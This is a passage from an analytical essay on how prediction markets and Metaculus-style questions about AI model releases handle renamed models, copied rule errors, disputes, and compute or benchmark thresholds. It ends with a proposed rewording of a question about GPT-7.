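where *q* is the chance traders already gave the wider reading. Shortly before the launch, they put the chance of a Gemini 3.5 by 31 May at 72%. If they had been 90% sure that it would count as a "3.2", the note was worth about 7 cents a share. If they had been evenly split, it was worth 36 cents, and someone with 1,000 No shares lost $360 without any news about Google.

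### Whether to clarify an open question

The main argument for a clarification is that traders will face the ruling eventually. If the resolver would have accepted Gemini 3.5 anyway, the clarification only meant that people who had read the rules narrowly took their losses earlier. It also protected everyone who traded afterwards, and let outsiders read the price as the probability of one event instead of a mixture of two.

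A platform that refuses to clarify its questions would need much better ones from the start. One commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* agreed that the average Manifold question is far too vague, but thought that many people wouldn't bother to write questions if they had to be as precise as Metaculus.

A drawback of clarifications is that they move money from traders whose reading may have been reasonable to those who read the text differently or saw the clarification first. Traders also have to trust whoever writes them. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* reports that after one disputed ruling, many users wanted Polymarket to leave such decisions to UMA voters and complained that they knew little about who wrote the clarifications.

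Traders can also lose a chance to profit by asking for a ruling. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one user pointed out that checking an unusual reading with the question's writer reveals it to other traders, and if the writer confirms it, someone else may see the answer first and take the profit. Another user thought traders should ask before betting, and had no sympathy for those who discovered an ambiguity afterwards. That is a fair rule for the community, but a trader who has spotted an ambiguity often has a reason not to ask about it.

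Metaculus' policy is a sensible compromise. Its administrators are most willing to clarify a question that opened recently, has contradictory criteria, or lacks a detail they can add without changing its meaning much. The Gemini note would pass this test. The exclusion of o1 from the price question would also pass, but less clearly, because the original text said only that the model would "ideally" come from the current training run. The plan to use o3 would fail because it substituted the price of a different product eight months after the question opened.

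### Mistakes copied from other questions

Some errors need correction rather than clarification, such as the mention of Anthropic in Polymarket's Grok 4 rules. Polymarket Explorer shows the mistake in the version for 30 September 2025, which had $180,000 in trading. The mention contradicted the last sentence of the same rules, which made xAI the primary source.

The error recurred in the next generation, where Accrue's *Grok 5 released by...?* again requires an announcement by Anthropic. ClearMarket's *Grok 5 released by December 31?* has the same text but names xAI instead of Anthropic. Polymarket's *Grok 5 released by...?*, for the June 2026 deadline, also names xAI. Polymarket may have corrected only some copies.

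Kalshi had a similar problem, with OpenAI listed as the source for questions about other companies' models. Solflare's page *When will xAI release Grok 4.2?* has the line "Outcome verified from OpenAI", as did its page for Kalshi's Claude 5 market. A ClearMarket record of Kalshi's Grok 5 question lists OpenAI's website as the source. Somebody probably set up these questions by copying one about an OpenAI model.

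Under Kalshi's template, naming OpenAI as the source for a market on an xAI release could in theory have made a Yes impossible, because OpenAI does not document xAI's releases. The error also affects who may trade, because Solflare's page bans employees of any source agency. That ban covers OpenAI's staff but not xAI's, who are most likely to know the launch date. Only a separate ban on trading with non-public information would stop them.

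Kalshi can correct such mistakes. Its 2022 filing on student debt cites a rule that lets Kalshi replace a source after trading begins if something undermines the source's reliability. Kalshi simply resolved the Claude 5 market Yes, as though the rules had named Anthropic.

This is compatible with Kalshi's strict reading of "a model called Mythos" because the cases differ. Nobody could seriously have bet on Claude 5 believing that OpenAI would have to announce it. Traders did rely on the word "Mythos", which had a plain meaning, and a looser reading would have taken money from those who had understood the rule.

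The Grok 4 rules accepted a successor to Grok 3. The person who adapted them for Grok 5 updated that number but kept the old comparison with the step from Grok 2 to Grok 3. Forgetting to update the number would have been a subtler error, but it could have been much harder to ignore. Grok 4 itself would have met the successor clause, and traders could have argued over whether to treat the line as a mistake.

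### Grok 5 on Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi's Grok 5 rule, as copied in ClearMarket's *Will xAI release Grok 5 by December 31, 2025?* (2026), identifies the model in a single sentence, which requires xAI to release "Grok 5" before the deadline. A second sentence requires public access, which can be through an expensive subscription. Polymarket's rule has eight sentences, including a successor clause and an exclusion for "Grok 4.5 or similar".

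On 3 June 2026, traders on the two platforms gave different chances of a release by the end of the month.

| 3 June, UTC | Kalshi | Polymarket | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:49 | 16% | 11% | 5 points |
| 14:52 | 14% | 6% | 8 points |

The name clauses can't explain the gap. Any model that xAI called Grok 5 met both clauses, but a successor under another name could qualify only on Polymarket, so the difference in naming should have made Polymarket's price higher.

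The access rules could explain a little of the gap. Kalshi explicitly accepted a launch limited to a high-priced plan, and Polymarket did not. Polymarket also required a clear public announcement by xAI. But to explain the whole gap, traders would have had to think that if Grok 5 launched in time to count on Kalshi, there was a 5/16, or 31%, chance that the launch wouldn't count on Polymarket. By the afternoon the figure was 8/14, or 57%. Such high chances are implausible, especially since Polymarket traders had treated GPT-4.5 as released when it was available only on a $200-a-month plan.

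Thin trading is a better explanation for the gap of a few points between the two prices. ClearMarket reports $3,884 in volume on Kalshi's contract and $50,727 on Polymarket's, and considers Polymarket's price more reliable. With so little money at stake, hardly anyone has a reason to close the gap.

The two prices for Grok 5 therefore reveal very little about naming risk. Wording had a much larger effect on the Mythos markets.

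### Few formal disputes over names

No Polymarket question on GPT-5, GPT-6, Claude 5 or Claude Fable 5 appears to have gone to a UMA vote over a model's name. None of the platforms seems to have annulled a question because a company renamed or renumbered its model. Other heavily traded questions, such as those on Gemini 3 and Grok 4.20, may have had disputes that attracted little notice.

Disputes are rare on Polymarket in general. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed events among 140,582 in October 2025, or about 0.4%. The true rate is somewhat higher, because their total included questions that were still open. Even so, at 0.4% the chance of seeing no dispute in a group of 50 questions is

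(1 − 0.004)^50 ≈ 0.82

so a clean record across a few dozen model questions is what one would expect even if they were no safer than the rest. The timing of a check also matters. Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* showed no active disputes in ten markets in late August 2026, but OpenAI had not yet released any model that traders could argue about.

The closest parallels come from outside AI. One Polymarket question, with more than $200 million in trading, was whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. Zelenskyy appeared in a dark jacket and trousers, and traders disagreed over whether these counted as a suit. UMA voters decided on No, which angered many traders. As with o1 and GPT-5, the dispute was about what to call something everybody could see.

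Availability has also caused disputes. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a vote on whether Polymarket's American platform counted as "live" once a small group of testers could use it. The same dispute could arise when an AI company opens a model to selected customers first, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

Another dispute was about the date of the evidence. A Polymarket question was about whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold some in the last days of May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 98.6% of the voting power backed No. A model that appears without an announcement just before a deadline could cause a similar dispute.

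Wen and colleagues also tested whether four language models could tell from a question's rules whether it would later be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that the clarity of the wording isn't decisive, and that disputes come mainly from events after the question opens. The test can't fully support this, since a better reader might have spotted problems the models missed. But the conclusion fits questions about model names, whose rules often look clear until the company picks a name nobody expected.

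The cost of a challenge also keeps many arguments from becoming formal disputes. Forcing a vote takes two bonds, or $1,500, if one trader pays for both challenges. Suppose the trader loses that money if the vote goes the other way, and ignore any reward for winning. Somebody with 6,000 No shares, like the trader who bought that many on Mythos for about $6, would break even with a chance of success of

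1,500 / (6,000 + 1,500) = 20%

With only 500 shares, the trader would need a 75% chance of winning. Someone whose argument about a name is decent but unlikely to win will usually accept the loss or complain in the comments.

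## Wording that holds up when names change

Formal disputes over model names are rare, but a name can still make a question resolve differently from the event it was meant to track. To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a company has a 0.8 probability of releasing a new flagship model by the deadline. If it does, the model has the expected name with probability 0.7. If the model has another name, a resolver accepts it as the successor with probability 0.5.

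| Question | Calculation | P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Will the company release a model with the expected name? | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Will it release that model or a successor? | 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) | 0.68 |
| Will it release a new flagship under any name? | 0.8 | 0.80 |

A forecaster who thinks only about the technology will enter 0.8 on all three. Under the Brier score, or squared error, 0.8 scores 0.04 if the question resolves Yes and 0.64 if a name turns it to No. On the exact-name question the forecaster can expect

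0.56 × 0.04 + 0.44 × 0.64 = 0.304

while a forecast of 0.56 would average 0.246. The difference, about 0.058, is the square of the 0.24 gap between the two forecasts. On the successor question the gap is 0.12 and the expected cost is about 0.014, so halving the naming risk cuts the cost of ignoring it to a quarter.

Even forecasters who allow for the name average 0.246, which is worse than the 0.16 they could expect on the release question. Their scores are worse because the company's choice of name adds uncertainty that knowing about AI does little to reduce.

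### What question-writing guides recommend

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* have no rule about product names, but several of their general rules apply. Writers should imagine edge cases, add fall-back criteria in case a source disappears, and consider how the rules would apply if something unexpected happened. A question should also pass the "Clairvoyance Test", meaning that somebody who could see the future would know for certain how it resolves. "OpenAI sells a model named GPT-7" passes, but replacing the name with "the successor to GPT-6" would make it fail, because a clairvoyant could know everything about the model and still not know what the writer meant by "successor".

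Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* warns against criteria that depend on a person or group using particular words, such as whether a losing candidate concedes an election. People under pressure choose vague words, and forecasters then argue about them. The checklist makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms. An official product name fits that exception, but "flagship" and "next generation" do not.

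Another item on the checklist is to remove any detail that complicates the question without making it more insightful. This is in tension with the advice on edge cases, so writers have to decide which surprises are likely enough to cover.

*Best practices for question writing*, a guide to questions about AI, describes two failures that also apply to questions about named models. In a "spurious resolution", an event meets the question's wording but not its intent. For example, a question about whether the US government will nationalise an AI lab could resolve Yes if the government nationalised Ford to make cars, because Ford has a self-driving research division. Similarly, a question about the release of GPT-7 could resolve Yes if OpenAI gave that name to a modest update. In a "trivial pathway", the answer depends on something uninteresting. The guide's example is a question about how efficiently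 the best AI player of the video game Dota 2 would learn, which forecasters could answer by guessing whether OpenAI would build a new one. If a question depends on an exact model name, forecasters may likewise end up guessing what name OpenAI's marketing staff will choose.

Terraform and Goldhaber's *AI Forecasting Infrastructure* introduced a shared dictionary of AI terms for forecasters, a council of AI researchers to help with resolutions, and a database of 76 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's research aims include writing good questions about complex, long-run topics. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* recommends deciding what event counts and naming the document that would prove it.

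### Fallbacks, higher versions and flagships

Question writers usually deal with renaming by adding a fallback. In the invented example, the fallback closes half the gap between the exact-name question and the release question. A renamed model has a 0.5 chance of being accepted, so forecasters can't tell whether it will count. A fallback works better when it depends on something people can observe, such as whether the new model replaces the old one as the default in the company's app.

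*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) provides evidence on such clauses. Traders had challenged 1,634 (0.31%) of the 529,408 Polymarket markets with a dispute record. The study compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. The odds of a dispute were 3.8 times as high for markets with any edge-case clause as for those with none. Among markets with such a clause, those that covered edge cases more fully had lower odds.

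Mahrous and Di Pietro think writers add these clauses when they foresee trouble, so the clauses signal risk rather than cause it. That is plausible, and it suggests that a writer who sees a need for a fallback should write it out in full. They searched for phrases about matters such as postponement, cancellation, ties and unavailable sources, but not renaming, so their study supports the point about names only by analogy.

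These results seem to conflict only slightly with those of Wen and colleagues, whose language models could barely tell from a market's rules whether it would end in a dispute. The model built by Mahrous and Di Pietro also used features such as the topic and type of source, and ranked a disputed market above an undisputed one 78% of the time. Even so, only about 1.7% of the 5% of markets it rated riskiest led to a dispute. Writers can therefore lower the risk of a dispute even though they can't predict which questions will have one.

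Polymarket's question on Grok 4.7 uses the rule "this version or higher". The rule still works when a version number is skipped, but not when a developer starts a new series such as o1. It may count even the smallest model in a new family.

The phrase "the company's next flagship" avoids names and numbers, but people may disagree about which model that is. Matthew Barnett needed three alternative criteria to define OpenAI's "next major release", and the market still resolved on the wrong model. Price doesn't reliably identify a flagship either, because OpenAI said GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model even though it was very expensive.

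### Training-compute thresholds

A question can instead ask when any model will pass a given amount of training compute. Metaculus' *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude* (2024) asks when the public will be able to download models trained with far more compute than GPT-4. A companion group asks when such models will be released at all. H559's page listed these medians for both:

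| Compute relative to GPT-4 | Released | Downloadable by the public |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | May 2029 | December 2031 |
| 1 million times | June 2032 | April 2032 |

The second row is inconsistent, because any model the public can download has been released. Only 21 people had forecast on one group and 11 on the other, too few to correct such mistakes. But no company can change the answers by choosing a model's name.

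The difficulty is finding out how much compute a company used. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked about a threshold of 10^27 operations before June 2027, and it shows how much drafting this takes:

1. A developer's own statement about its compute comes first.
2. Without one, Epoch AI's estimate decides, however low Epoch AI's stated confidence in it.
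3. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates, the RAND team consults experts or other research organisations.
4. If an estimate arrives late, the question resolves as of the model's publication date, and later forecasts don't count.
5. If a model published before the question opened turns out to have passed the threshold, RAND annuls the question.

These rules cover nearly everything except the end of the RAND Forecasting Initiative itself, which closed before the deadline.

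The threshold was not far away. Epoch AI gives Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run, and puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at about fivefold a year. At that rate, doubling takes

ln(2) / ln(5) ≈ 0.43 years

or about five months. The date on which the question resolves could therefore depend as much on what developers disclose as on what they train.

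Estimates can also turn a question about compute into a question about capability, because Epoch AI has sometimes inferred a language model's compute from its benchmark scores when developers revealed too little. If a model was unusually good for its size, as GPT-5 seems to have been, this method might overestimate its compute.

A model could also meet a compute threshold without forecasters learning much about the frontier. Epoch AI notes, for example, that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating rival companies' best models.

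Relying on a government doesn't remove the difficulty. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) was about whether the government would find that a model had been trained with at least 10^26 operations. The community gave this a 90% chance. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that required developers to report training runs above that size. The revocation may well be the reason for the annulment.

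Other questions about training have had mixed results. Tamay's (2022) Metaculus question resolved to 2.1 × 10^25 in October 2023, compared with a community forecast of 1.3 × 10^25. Barnett's (2022) question about what would go into training a model resolved Ambiguous at the start of 2025.

### Benchmark and task-length thresholds

A threshold on a test measures capability more directly, and "any model" removes the need to decide which product counts. But the test can change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizons in human working time. In January 2026, it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026).

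| Model | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 snapshot | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

GPT-5 would have failed a three-hour threshold on the old tasks and passed it on the new ones. A relative threshold, such as "30 times GPT-4's horizon", has the same problem. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times GPT-4's on the old tasks (138 vs. 5.4 minutes) and 61 times on the new ones (214 vs. 3.5 minutes). The rules should therefore name the set of tasks, or accept the first estimate METR publishes for a model and ignore revisions.

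Models can also become too capable for a test to measure precisely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March, METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is too wide to show whether the model had already passed 24 hours.

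In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The page also listed three recent models, including GPT-5.5, without an estimate, so a question on GPT-5.5's horizon could have had no answer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November METR had put public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. A question with a 24-hour threshold would need a rule on whether the new tasks counted.

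These errors need not move a date very far. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to

log₂(2.3) × 3.6 ≈ 4.3 months

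Counting GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5 as the next model after GPT-4 makes the date more than five months later. For someone interested in capability, a threshold that any model can meet is usually better, provided the rules specify the test.

### Paired questions

A writer can also ask about the name and the event in separate questions. Dividing one price by the other isolates the naming risk, as it did for Gemini 3.5 and 3.2. In the invented example, dividing 0.56 by 0.80 gives the 0.70 chance of the expected name.

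The division works only if every release that satisfies the name question also satisfies the other. The two questions need the same company, deadline and access rule, and preferably the same platform. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compares two markets on New York's highest temperature. Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport, so the two markets can resolve differently. Metaculus advises writers not to make one question's criteria depend on another question, so both questions should state the shared terms in full.

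A question about a model's name can also be paired with one about a capability. Dividing one price by the other no longer gives a conditional probability, because a GPT-7 might fall short of the capability threshold. The two answers are still informative together, since Yes on the name and No on the capability would suggest that the developer gave a major version number to a modest model. The main drawback is that two questions split the same small group of forecasters.

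### How often automatically written questions are ambiguous

Researchers now use language models to write forecasting questions in bulk, and their checks give some idea of how often wording fails. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had one model write about 745,000 questions from news articles and another check them. The checker rejected 60% of the questions, most often because the article did not give an unambiguous answer.

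The correct answers were often names, and a separate model judged whether a forecaster's answer meant the same thing. It had to recognise, for example, that "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" are one person. Two such graders agreed on about 97% of answers. Product names are likely to be harder to match, because an extra word, such as "Terra" in "GPT-6.1 Terra", can mean a different model.

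In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) started with 14,073 draft questions and kept 1,499 after strict checks by AI agents. An expert then resolved 100 of these by hand and found three that needed annulment. From this, the researchers estimate an annulment rate of 3.9% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%), compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Experts who reviewed 149 of the questions rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, although an AI checker had given all 149 its top rating for clarity.

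The comparison with Metaculus is biased in favor of the automatic system. All the system's questions resolved within about three months, which left companies little time to rename anything, while H559's question on GPT-5 stayed open for 29 months. Bosse and colleagues also sorted the questions into 12 topics, none of which was AI models. The three annulments are still instructive because all of them came from missing data rather than disputed definitions.

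Automatic resolvers also make mistakes. The system got four of the 100 hand-checked questions wrong, including two it should have annulled. Three Gemini 3 Pro agents did most of the resolving, and on their own they would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. Such an agent would probably answer Yes or No to "Is this the successor to GPT-6?" even if the rules gave it no basis for either.

### Rewriting a question about GPT-7

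The question "Will GPT-7 be released by 31 December 2027?" has a clear name and deadline but little else. If its writer wants to know whether OpenAI will release a new generation of its main model to the public, the rules could read as follows.

| Part | Rewritten text |
|---|---|
| Title | Will OpenAI release GPT-7 or higher, or a new default model without a GPT number, by 31 December 2027? |
| Name clause | A model counts if its official name contains "GPT" and a version number of 7 or more. Any tier or suffix is allowed. |
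| Successor clause | A model without a GPT version number counts if OpenAI lists it as a new model and makes it the default on any paid ChatGPT plan. |
| Exclusion clause | A model with a GPT version number below 7 never counts, however good it is. Models that only make images, sound or video do not count. |
| Systems | If OpenAI sells several models as one system, the system's name decides. |
| Availability clause | Any adult in the United States must be able to use the model in ChatGPT or the API, free or at a published price, by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027. Access by invitation or approval does not count. |
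| Sources | OpenAI's announcements and documentation decide. A name that appears by mistake, with no usable model behind it, does not count. |
| Company | "OpenAI" includes any company that takes over its models. |
| Otherwise | The question resolves No. A change of name is not a reason for annulment. |

The title is clumsy, but it fits the rules, which don't require an exact name. The words "version number" matter because OpenAI has already released gpt-oss-120b, where 120 is the number of parameters in billions. The rule about mistaken names is adapted from Polymarket's Grok 4.7 question, which ruled out labelling errors and placeholder text. That question also shows why the rules need a line about the company, since Grok's maker is SpaceXAI in its rules but still xAI in the commentary below them.

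Four changes by OpenAI would test the wording, and a merged system could take two forms.

| Change | Original question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Rename: the new default model is "Orion 1" | No, or an argument | Yes |
| Skipped number: GPT-8 follows GPT-6.5 | No, or an argument | Yes |
| Silent update: much better weights appear under the name GPT-6.2 | No | No |
| Merged system named GPT-7, with some older models inside | Probably Yes | Yes |
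| Merged system named only "ChatGPT" | No, or an argument | Yes only if OpenAI lists a new model |

The rewritten question has a definite answer in each case, although not always the one its writer would like. It could resolve No for a silent update that is a bigger advance than most new generations, and Yes for a system named GPT-7 that has hardly anything new in it. It could also resolve Yes if a cheap model without a GPT number became the default on the cheapest paid plan.

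A second question would catch most of these cases. It could ask whether any OpenAI model that meets the same access rule will score at least 10 points above GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's capability index, with both scores taken from the same edition. If Epoch AI had not tested a suitable model by 31 March 2028, the question would have to be annulled. The 10-point margin is a placeholder, and the writer should pick one that leaves the answer in real doubt.

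If the clearer successor clause raised the chance of accepting a renamed model from 0.5 to 0.9, the question in the invented example would be worth

0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.776

That is only 2.4 percentage points below the chance of the release itself.

The short sentences are deliberate. Mahrous and Di Pietro found that each extra school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. They measured difficulty by Flesch–Kincaid grade, which rises by 0.39 for each word added to the average sentence, so cutting the average from 30 words to 15 lowers the grade by nearly six. Short sentences also make it easier to notice that a term such as "successor" is undefined, though the question still has to include a definition.

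### When to leave the name in

Sometimes people want to forecast the name itself. A publisher planning a guide to GPT-7 needs to know what name to print on the cover, and a rival may care about the publicity that comes with a new whole-number version. The name can also reflect the company's judgment of the model, as GPT-4.5's number may have done.

Metaculus distinguishes questions about what a source will do from questions about the underlying facts. A writer can ask when the World Health Organization will announce the end of a pandemic, which is a different event from the pandemic ending. But Metaculus administrators assume a question is about the facts unless the author stresses otherwise, so a writer who wants a question to depend on a model's name needs to say so.

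Model names also attract forecasters, and even a well-drafted question is of little use if nobody answers it. H559's question on GPT-5 drew about 1,200 people, and Metaculus' question on whether OpenAI would announce GPT-5 in 2025 drew 393. The question group on models with far more compute than GPT-4 drew only 21.

Naming risk may also be small compared with uncertainty about timing. H559's page once showed a median forecast, from 15 forecasters, of 6 May 2027 for the release of GPT-6. OpenAI used the expected number but launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eight months earlier than the median forecast.

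The question "Will OpenAI sell a model with 'GPT-7' in its official name by 31 December 2027?" is about the label itself, so it needs only the access and source rules. A successor clause would make it worse, because the question could then resolve Yes on a model called Orion.
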